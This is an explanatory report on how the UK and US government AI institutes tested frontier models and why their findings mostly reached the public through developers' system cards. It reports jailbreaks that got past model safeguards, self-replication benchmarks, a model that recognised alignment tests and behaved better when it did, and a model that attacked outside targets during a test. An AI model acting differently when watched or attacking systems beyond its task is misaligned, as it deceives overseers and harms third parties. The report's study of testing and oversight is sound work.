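# Why public evidence of frontier AI risk came mostly from developers rather than government testers

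## Who tests frontier AI models and where the results appear

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Since November 2023, the British and American governments have each run an institute that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before the companies release them. These tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The institutes work under voluntary access agreements, in which a developer gives them access to its models, usually on confidential terms.

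The two institutes tested dozens of models but for a long time published little about any of them by name. The public learned about a particular model's risks mostly from the company that made and sold it, through a document called a system card (some developers say model card). A system card describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through, its risks and its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that the developer adds against misuse.

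### Institutes, developers and outside evaluators

The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, so AISI fits both names. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* (November 2024) that its purpose was to give governments measurements of how safe advanced AI is, and that it does not issue safety certificates or endorse models. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), a later director, linked the change of name to a narrower remit.

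The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he directed it to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its core work was largely unchanged.

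By November 2026 the US center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The same article puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports a smaller gap, with the UK institute having almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. On either estimate, the US tester is much smaller than the British one, although most of the leading developers are based in the US.

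Five of those developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that by May 2026 all five had agreed to let the US institute test models before release; OpenAI and Anthropic had done so since 2024. These companies do not release the files of their leading models, so outsiders can test an unreleased one only with the company's help. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have instead released open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so outsiders can test them and publish the results without the company's permission. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US institute downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers.

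Third-party evaluators are separate from both developers and government testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a survey of the field with a proposal for reform, names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of a small group of specialised private testers. These organisations depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, and the paper argues for more outside auditing, so its complaints about access come from people who have a stake in the issue as well as experience running the tests. On some points the paper openly relies on that experience because nobody has published better evidence.

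### What the tests measure

Cyber evaluations range from single puzzles to whole simulated break-ins. The UK's AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. Models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by December 2025, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

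ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that the US institute also runs, is an example of such scoring. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 goals the model achieves, ranging from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

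The largest tests are cyber ranges, mock networks that the model must take over from an initial foothold. One called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model that finishes it can attack small, weakly defended systems without help. It has not shown that it could beat a guarded network, because the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route through, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) points out.

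An exam is the quickest way to test models in biology and chemistry. The UK institute keeps two private sets of questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and a model first beat the biology experts in 2024. Producing a pathogen takes much more than answering such questions, so the institute also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed. Its uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, measure whether AI helps novices or students with a potentially harmful task.

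Loss of human control is harder to test because it is hypothetical, so testers measure the abilities it would require. RepliBench, a UK benchmark, breaks self-replication into parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to them. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best-performing models did well on the early parts and struggled with the later ones. AISI acknowledges that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted. Evaluators therefore also test propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users under certain conditions.

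Safeguards need separate tests because a dangerous ability matters less if nobody can use it. A specialist looks for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals, and the useful measure is how long it takes to find one. In every system it tested, the UK institute found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. However, the effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

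When a model refuses a hacking task, a tester can't tell whether it could have done it. Testers therefore want to test the model with its safeguards off, to see its full ability, and also as customers will get it. Only the developer can supply the unfiltered version of a closed model. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the abilities of the American comparison models with their system-level filters disabled, then tested security and safeguards on the public configuration.

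### From access to release

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation run before the model goes on sale, and it begins with a contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as confidential and negotiated case by case, with terms covering the scope of the tests, access to the model and the right to publish. So before testing starts, the parties may already have decided what the public will read.

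The developer then gives access to a version of the model, typically through an API, which lets testers send prompts and receive answers. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. The institutes have also had more access than most outsiders. Brundage and colleagues mention limited internal documentation and some access to the model's written-out reasoning. Evaluators of any kind have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

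Evaluators have a few weeks at best, and often only days, to test a model, whereas aviation certification takes months. They use automated question sets for a quick reading, specialists in the relevant threat to probe the model by hand, and agents to work through longer tasks. Tests can go wrong when the developer caps the number of queries too low, when connection faults show up only after hours of running, or when the developer updates the model halfway through and makes the earlier results worthless.

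Testers then report weaknesses to the developer, which can try to repair them before launch, and report the model's abilities to government. In the US, these findings reach government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that the US institute convenes to work on AI and national security. Its members may also join the tests. The UK institute says that until the end of 2025 it shared its results primarily with other parts of government and with the companies.

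The last step is the release, which the access agreements leave to the developer. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the US institute, and the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either. When the Trump administration held back models by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, the US institute was only peripherally involved. No step in this process requires an institute to publish its findings.

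### Where a finding can end up

The most direct way for an institute to publish its results is in its own report. If the report identifies the model tested, it is a named report, and readers can compare it with the developer's claims. In November 2024 the two institutes jointly published a named report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some results can't be published this way. Ilott and Leung noted that test results often contain sensitive material, which is plausible for a working jailbreak or a biological protocol but less obviously so for a summary score.

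More often, a finding has appeared in a passage that the developer wrote for its system card. Brundage and colleagues found that this is the most common way the results of outside assessments reach the public, but that these passages give little detail. Many cards mention external testers only in general terms and include little about their methods. Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessor. Other cards are more detailed. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's cards for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from the US institute.

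Third-party evaluators sometimes publish their own results. METR and Irregular have published fuller accounts of tests that system cards describe briefly, and METR has reviewed an Anthropic risk report about sabotage by the company's own models. These accounts are partly independent, because the evaluator chooses the wording but its agreement with the developer determines how much it can disclose.

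The remaining outlet is the private or classified briefing, which gives outsiders nothing to read. The US institute's 2026 agreements provide for testing in classified settings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026 officials told the institute to stop issuing public assessments while its internal testing continued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing scheme from a nonprofit that had sued for them.

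### Counting what came out

The table compares what each institute says it tested with the named reports it published. The testing figures are running totals because neither institute publishes annual figures.

| Year | UK institute: models tested | UK institute: named reports | US institute: evaluations completed | US institute: named reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from November) | no separate figure | none known | no figure | none known |
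| 2024 | 16 by November | 2, both joint with the US | no figure | 2, both joint with the UK |
| 2025 | over 30 by December | at least 1 | no figure | 2 |
| 2026 | no figure | at least 5 by 26 October, 1 of them joint | more than 40 by May | 3, 1 of them joint |

The count of British reports comes from the dated list of posts on AISI's website and includes each post of test results whose title or one-line summary names a model. The figures are therefore lower bounds. For example, they exclude an early 2026 post covering seven models on two cyber ranges because its summary names none of them, though the full text may name them all. The five reports counted for 2026 cover Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, a pair of Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The count also excludes an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during one of AISI's own tests,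 because it is closer to an accident report than to an evaluation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is not counted because it pools its results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public analysis of the trends it had seen in two years of testing.

The count for the US institute includes the two joint reports of 2024, a 2025 evaluation of several DeepSeek models that NIST lists among its news, and CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. For 2026 it includes the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April, the assessment of GLM-5.2, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. All five reports since the start of 2025 evaluate Chinese models and use American models for comparison. Some dates are uncertain. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July 2026 but quotes Z.ai's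 market value as of 17 July, so the institute must have finished or revised it later. The count may also be missing a deleted page, since the Commerce Department took down the May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements without explanation.

The figure of "more than 40" comes from that announcement. It counts completed evaluations, though some secondary accounts wrongly describe these as published. It includes evaluations done before and after release, and may count several for one model, so it is not directly comparable with the British count of models. By then the US institute had produced about five named reports.

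The British record was similarly thin until 2026. When the UK institute announced in November 2024 that it had evaluated 16 models, no results post on its list had a model's name in the title or summary. The first such post appeared six days later. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and its three reports on named models covered five of them.

System cards should have a column too, but there is no reliable yearly total. Brundage and colleagues draw on the cards throughout their survey but don't give one. There are also no agreed rules for counting them, for example on whether an updated card counts as a new one or whether Anthropic's joint card for Mythos and Fable counts once or twice. The claim that developers supplied most of the public evidence therefore rests on the small number of government reports and the finding that outside results usually appeared inside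 system cards, not on a ratio of cards to reports.

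## 2023 and 2024: voluntary access, unnamed results and two joint reports

### The Bletchley agreement

On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of frontier models. They met at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI took part. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk but did not join the agreement on testing.

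The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement from the chair of the session, sets out the terms. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated these models before and after release for risks to national security, public safety and society. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. The participants named public trust in AI safety as their shared objective, but none committed to publishing anything. The statement includes no deadlines, penalties or procedure for companies that decline to provide a model.

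In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. But the companies still controlled access to their models, and British officials already knew from experience that this control mattered a great deal.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release. The following month he announced that the companies had promised "early or priority access", though nobody had yet settled what that meant in practice.

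The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed deeper study than chatting with the models. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too. Officials found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than pressing them, because the institute's work depended on access.

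If a model ran on a company's computers, the company's staff could watch the government's tests, and some researchers worried that the company might then adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can give detailed experimental advice on the first can do so on the second.

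The UK institute still had no legal power to demand a model at the end of 2024. The Labour Party, which won the general election that summer, had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but no bill had reached Parliament by January 2025. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards giving it power and independence. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime".

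### The UK institute's publication policy

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published three months after the summit, set out the institute's policy on publication. The institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and to hold back proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on the answers, and the institute would then learn very little from a high or low score.

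The institute also described itself as a "secondary check", not a regulator. It couldn't test every model, so it selected models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power was used to train them and how widely available they would be.

The exam argument is a good reason to hide the questions, but it gives little reason to hide the score or the name of the model. The exception for proprietary information is vaguer. It certainly covers an unreleased model, and a company might claim that it also covers an embarrassing result from a model already on sale. The policy did not specify who would choose the "select portion", how soon the institute would publish results, or whether it would name the model. The institute could therefore publish almost nothing and still follow its policy.

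The same document contained early findings that the institute had presented at Bletchley. Its researchers had put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. With the company Faculty AI, the institute had found that users could get past some models' safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. It did not say which models produced any of these results. The missing names hardly matter for a general warning about the direction of AI, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a product. The institute also warned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

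UK AISI was slow to gain access to models. In spring 2024, press reports claimed that several laboratories had still not let the institute test their models before release. In the institute's *Fourth progress report*, published that May, its chair wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies, but mentioned only one frontier model that it had tested before deployment, which he did not name. One model in about six months is consistent with both the press reports and the chair's account. By then the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, so a shortage of testers probably wasn't the main obstacle.

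### Five models under colour names

UK AISI published its first detailed results in the same month. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five language models from major laboratories, which the institute called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already in public use, so the institute didn't need permission to access them.

The institute's cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text by solving a security problem. The set included 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public challenges for university students and 10 private challenges that experts had written for the institute. Each model had three attempts at each challenge. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they sometimes reverse-engineered a file, which means working out what a program does without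 its source code, but made no progress on the other types of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so they probably hadn't just memorised published solutions.

The chemistry and biology test had over 600 private questions. The institute compared the models with experts who had doctorates or relevant work experience and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models performed about as well as these experts, but the comparison relied on few people. Eleven experts shared the advanced biology questions, only two answered the basic biology set, and three answered each of the other two sets. The automatic grader was also unreliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

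The institute then tested whether models could work alone on software tasks. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, while Green completed fewer than 10%. Purple and Blue completed none of the longer tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. They often began with a good plan, then failed to check their work or correct an early mistake.

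The safeguard results were the most worrying. The institute asked four of the models harmful questions, some from a public collection and some of its own, first plainly and then with simple attacks. The model Green answered up to 28% of the institute's own harmful questions without an attack. With an attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The institute found that the attacks did not substantially reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so a jailbroken model could also give correct answers to harmful ones.

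These findings are useful, but outsiders couldn't do much with them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers knew neither which models the institute had tested nor whether it had used the latest versions. A hospital or bank considering buying access to a model couldn't tell whether it was the one labelled Green. Outsiders also couldn't compare the scores with the developers' own claims. The institute gave each of the five companies detailed findings about its own model, so the companies learned more than their customers did.

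Confidentiality does not easily explain the colour names. The models were already public, and the institute attacked them through the standard interface that any paying customer could use. It could also have named them without printing the attacks. The institute's post does not include a reason for the anonymity. The institute may have worried that readers would use an immature set of tests to rank the models, and it did stress that the results were only a snapshot. It may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing companies whose unreleased models it hoped to test next. Both motives would have led to the same decision, so there is little basis for favouring one over the other.

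### The June 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The next known test was of an unreleased model, and the public learned about it from the developer. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and added a section on it to its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes the relevant passage. The UK institute had tested a nearly final version before release and shared its results with the US institute, an early use of the joint testing agreement they had signed in April.

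The forum post guessed that the UK institute had only shallow access, on the assumption that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The concern about shallow access is still sound, because users have months to find a dangerous ability that testers missed.

UK AISI described the access it wanted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from its first year. It asked for a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators. It estimated that a light, mostly automated round of tests would take one to two weeks and the most thorough kind several weeks. It also gave code names to each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise to keep details of the work from staff outside the testing team.

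The same post lists independent checking of companies' safety claims as one benefit of outside evaluation, and adds that it supports public confidence. A private check can improve a model and inform ministers, but it can do little for public confidence unless the public sees the result.

### Why an institute might hesitate to publish

An institute that relies on voluntary access has to consider how publishing results on one model could affect its access to the next. A company annoyed by what the institute publishes can refuse the next test, shorten it or offer a less useful version of the model.

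The following example is invented, but it shows how much could be at stake. Suppose that an institute has just tested a company's model. The company will offer its next model with probability *p*, and after each further test it faces the same choice with the same probability. Once it refuses, access ends for good. The chance of at least one more test is *p*, the chance of at least two more is *p*², and so on. The expected number of further tests is the sum of these chances:

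*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.95, the institute can expect to test 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 more models. If publishing named results lowers *p* to 0.70, the expected number falls to 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. The company is still more likely than not to cooperate each time, but the institute can expect almost 17 fewer tests. If it cares only about the total value of those future tests, publishing makes sense only when a published test is worth more than eight times as much as a private one.

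Even a small loss of goodwill does a lot of harm when relations are good. A fall from 0.95 to 0.93 cuts the expected number from 19 to about 13. This gives an institute a reason to be cautious even if no company has ever threatened it.

The example makes strong assumptions. A real company can refuse once and come back later. It also has its own reasons to continue, because the tests give it advice on its safeguards and help from people with national-security expertise. And a good result in a named report might make a company more willing to cooperate. None of the figures for *p* comes from data. The important unknown is how far publication lowers *p*, if at all.

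If the law required companies to provide their models for testing regardless of what the institute published, *p* would be close to 1 and the institute would have much less to lose by publishing. Britain's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing could have had this effect, depending on the powers that came with it.

### The American agreements of August 2024

The US institute got its first formal access to unreleased models on 29 August 2024, when it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart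 to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". NIST tied them to President Biden's executive order on AI and to voluntary commitments the companies had made to his administration. These ties gave the agreements political backing but also made them depend on one administration's policy and the companies' consent.

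The announcement summarises the memoranda without reproducing their text, and it doesn't mention publishing test results. It doesn't state whether a company could review a report before publication, ask for cuts or block it. It also doesn't specify how long before release the institute would get a model, whether it would get a version without safeguards, or how either side could end the arrangement.

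The institutes shared their findings with the developers before release. Within four months they had published reports on one model from each company, so the agreements must have allowed reports that named the model in at least some circumstances.

### The two joint reports

The first joint report, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described its publication as the first time the two institutes had shared results of this kind. The second, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release.

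Each institute ran its own tests and compared notes with the other on methods and interpretation, so the testing was only partly joint. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that they left out safeguards for o1 and compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

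The table gives the main scores. A hacking challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
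| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the differences are small, and some are based on very few tasks. The UK institute had only 14 apprentice-level tasks when it tested the upgraded Claude, so the gap between 36% and 29% amounts to about one task. The 2.5-point gap on the 40 American challenges also amounts to about one. The clearest gain was on those American challenges, where o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them could.

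Scores for the same model also changed between reports. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the upgraded model 36% on the British apprentice tasks. A month later, in their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the same Claude model 46%. Both reports describe 47 challenges with the same mix of public and private tasks, but the number at apprentice level fell from 14 to 13. The o1 report also gives two different scores for o1 on these tasks, 46% in the introduction to the cyber tests and 36% in the results. A ten-point difference on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at hacking than another.

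The US institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without outside tools, the upgraded Claude generally did much worse than human experts, though it matched them at reading tables. With software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. The o1 model performed about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools. The UK institute tested biology too, but said in both reports that it would not publish its findings "at this time".

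The least flattering result was that both institutes got past Claude's safeguards. The US institute did so in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. The UK institute used both public and private jailbreaks and found that users could routinely get around the safeguards. The institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, and that a developer may have protections they had not tested.

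In both reports, the institutes said they had limited time, called their findings preliminary, and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. They spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, so a user who spent more might get more out of the model. For the first report, they had tuned their testing software mainly for Claude, which could have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage.

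The problems with o1 were more serious. The early version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers wrote workarounds, but a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. This version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, which may be why the report has no safeguards section. The UK institute acknowledged that it couldn't estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Only two of the institute's tasks were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state-backed attacker.

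The developers published almost nothing about these tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing in one sentence. OpenAI noted in its o1 system card that the institutes had evaluated a version of the model, but that the card did not include the results. Unusually, the government's findings were available only in the government's reports.

### What the reports rule out

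The two reports are strong evidence that the access agreements did not forbid publication, which would have been a simple explanation for the later silence. Both companies had signed agreements with the US institute and supplied unreleased models, and the institutes still named both models in public. They even published the finding that Anthropic's safeguards were easy to get around.

Sensitive material did not prevent publication either. The UK institute left out its biology findings and kept most of its private hacking tasks secret, but it published the scores on those tasks. It also described a handful of them in a line each, enough to show what kind of skill they involved. The institutes could have done the same for other models.

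Anthropic and OpenAI may have had a veto over publication, approving these two reports but remaining able to block later ones. Approval would have been fairly easy in 2024 because neither model looked much more dangerous than its competitors. The institutes had not yet had to decide whether to publish an alarming result about a model that a company was about to sell.

The UK institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, but the public heard about the test only in January 2025, when three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that weren't already known. If they were right, the result went unpublished even though it contained little to alarm the public or embarrass Google. Unlike both companies in the joint reports, Google had no testing agreement with the US institute at the time. With so few cases, any link between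 having an agreement and having results published may be a coincidence.

Publishing also took work. The report on Claude runs to more than 40 pages, and the testers had to fix faulty tasks, rerun evaluations and explain their methods in the few weeks around a launch. An institute with a small staff might reasonably have spent that time testing another model. The workload could justify shorter or less frequent reports, but it doesn't explain why the US institute later published several on Chinese models and none devoted to an American one. It published them before its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated in 2026, while the terms that had allowed the two joint reports were still in place.

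## 2025: government findings reported inside developers' system cards

The two institutes published no joint report in 2025, although they kept testing American models before release. In its May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described both institutes' testing of Opus 4 in about 90 words. A joint test of an Anthropic model six months earlier had led to a public report of more than 40 pages.

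### Four system cards, May to August 2025

The passage on Opus 4 names the two institutes and the areas they examined: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and the model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic added that it would send the institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its own report on the model's capabilities. It gave no scores or findings from the government tests and mentioned no changes made in response to them.

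Anthropic disclosed much more about its own tests. On the preceding pages, it reported that Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 hacking challenges on web applications, 8 of 22 on cryptography, and 22 of 39 from a public collection called Cybench. Readers could not see whether either government got similar results.

OpenAI's July system card, *ChatGPT agent*, contains more about government testing, in a paragraph of just under 200 words. The product is a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had decided to treat it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave prototypes to the UK and US institutes, which tried to get past the biological safeguards using requests that OpenAI supplied. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, the testers found seven universal attacks, which work across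 many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI patched all seven. It called the UK institute's work "thorough and instructive" and reported no separate finding from the US institute.

OpenAI left out how long the attacks took to find, how often they worked and how much dangerous information they extracted. In the same card, it gave more detail about private testers' work. FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. SecureBio's results fill several pages and are broken down by test. On one set of ten hard biology questions, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Describing a working attack is riskier than publishing a test score, which could explain some of the difference. But knowing how many hours testers spent looking for an attack doesn't help anyone repeat it, and OpenAI published that number for FAR.AI.

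In August, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the company did not arrange new pre-deployment evaluations with governments because the model was only an incremental improvement. Anthropic's own automated tests supported this, with Opus 4.1 solving 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Skipping a full round of government tests for such a small change seems reasonable. However, the card also says that earlier outside assessments of Opus 4 remain relevant to the new model's risks, and it refers readers to the May card, which contains no results from the institutes.

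OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, and its system card, *GPT-5*, has two paragraphs on government testing, about 200 words in all. Both institutes tested the model's abilities in cyber, biology and chemistry, as well as its safeguards, but OpenAI gave no capability scores from either. The only findings are from the UK institute's safeguards team. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals without making its answers worse, though a separate monitor then flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it wrote the card.

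| Model and card | Institutes that tested it before release | Length of passage | Government findings given | Change the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | UK and US | about 90 words | none | none |
| ChatGPT agent, OpenAI | UK and US | just under 200 words | seven universal attacks | patched all seven |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic | no new evaluations | about 70 words | none | none |
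| GPT-5, OpenAI | UK and US | about 200 words | several jailbreaks, one past every layer | still patching that one |

The UK institute's finding on GPT-5 was more serious than those of the private testers in the same card. FAR.AI spent 80 hours attacking the model and found no jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced high-quality output. Gray Swan, which runs a public platform for such attacks, collected 277 high-quality reports from 28,367 attempts, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed examples and judged that its monitor would have blocked nearly all of them. It gave no comparable figures for the UK institute's jailbreak.

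OpenAI had given the institute advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack by showing it the design of the monitoring system, the internal policy on biological content and the monitor models' written-out reasoning. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the same jailbreak through a normal account would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. That may well be true, but readers can't judge it without knowing how many flags the institute triggered or how long the work took.

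The GPT-5 card also mentions a "newly signed, updated agreement" between OpenAI and the US institute. The 2024 terms, which had allowed the joint report on o1, had therefore changed for OpenAI by August 2025. This was before the institute published its first report on a Chinese model that autumn, and well before the 2026 renegotiation. OpenAI did not say what the new agreement allowed the institute to publish, so the o1 report is weaker evidence about whether the institute could name OpenAI's later models.

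### A finding that weakened the developer's own tests

Developers sometimes passed on government findings that made their own evidence look worse. In late September, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gave the UK institute its own subsection of about a page in the part on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends).

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the institute, the evaluator Apollo Research and Anthropic all found that the model was much better than its predecessors at recognising its situation. It identified many alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will treat ordinary users. Anthropic published the finding even though this problem affects its own results as much as anyone else's.

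The institute got little public credit for its testing. Fortune (2025) called the testers "two outside AI research organizations" and didn't mention in that passage that one of them was part of the British government.

Putting findings in a system card was practical because the developer already publishes one at launch and can decide quickly which details of its own product to reveal. The institute also didn't have to write a separate report. The work had changed too. The joint reports of 2024 consisted mainly of scores from fixed tests, which fit easily into a table. Repeated attacks on safeguards produce a list of weaknesses, which nobody should publish in full while they can still be exploited. But this explains only part of what was missing, because both institutes also measured GPT-5's abilities in cyber, biology and chemistry, and those results could have gone into a table as the o1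 results had.

### The September 2025 posts on safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two institutes. The posts contained much more information about the weaknesses than the system cards did.

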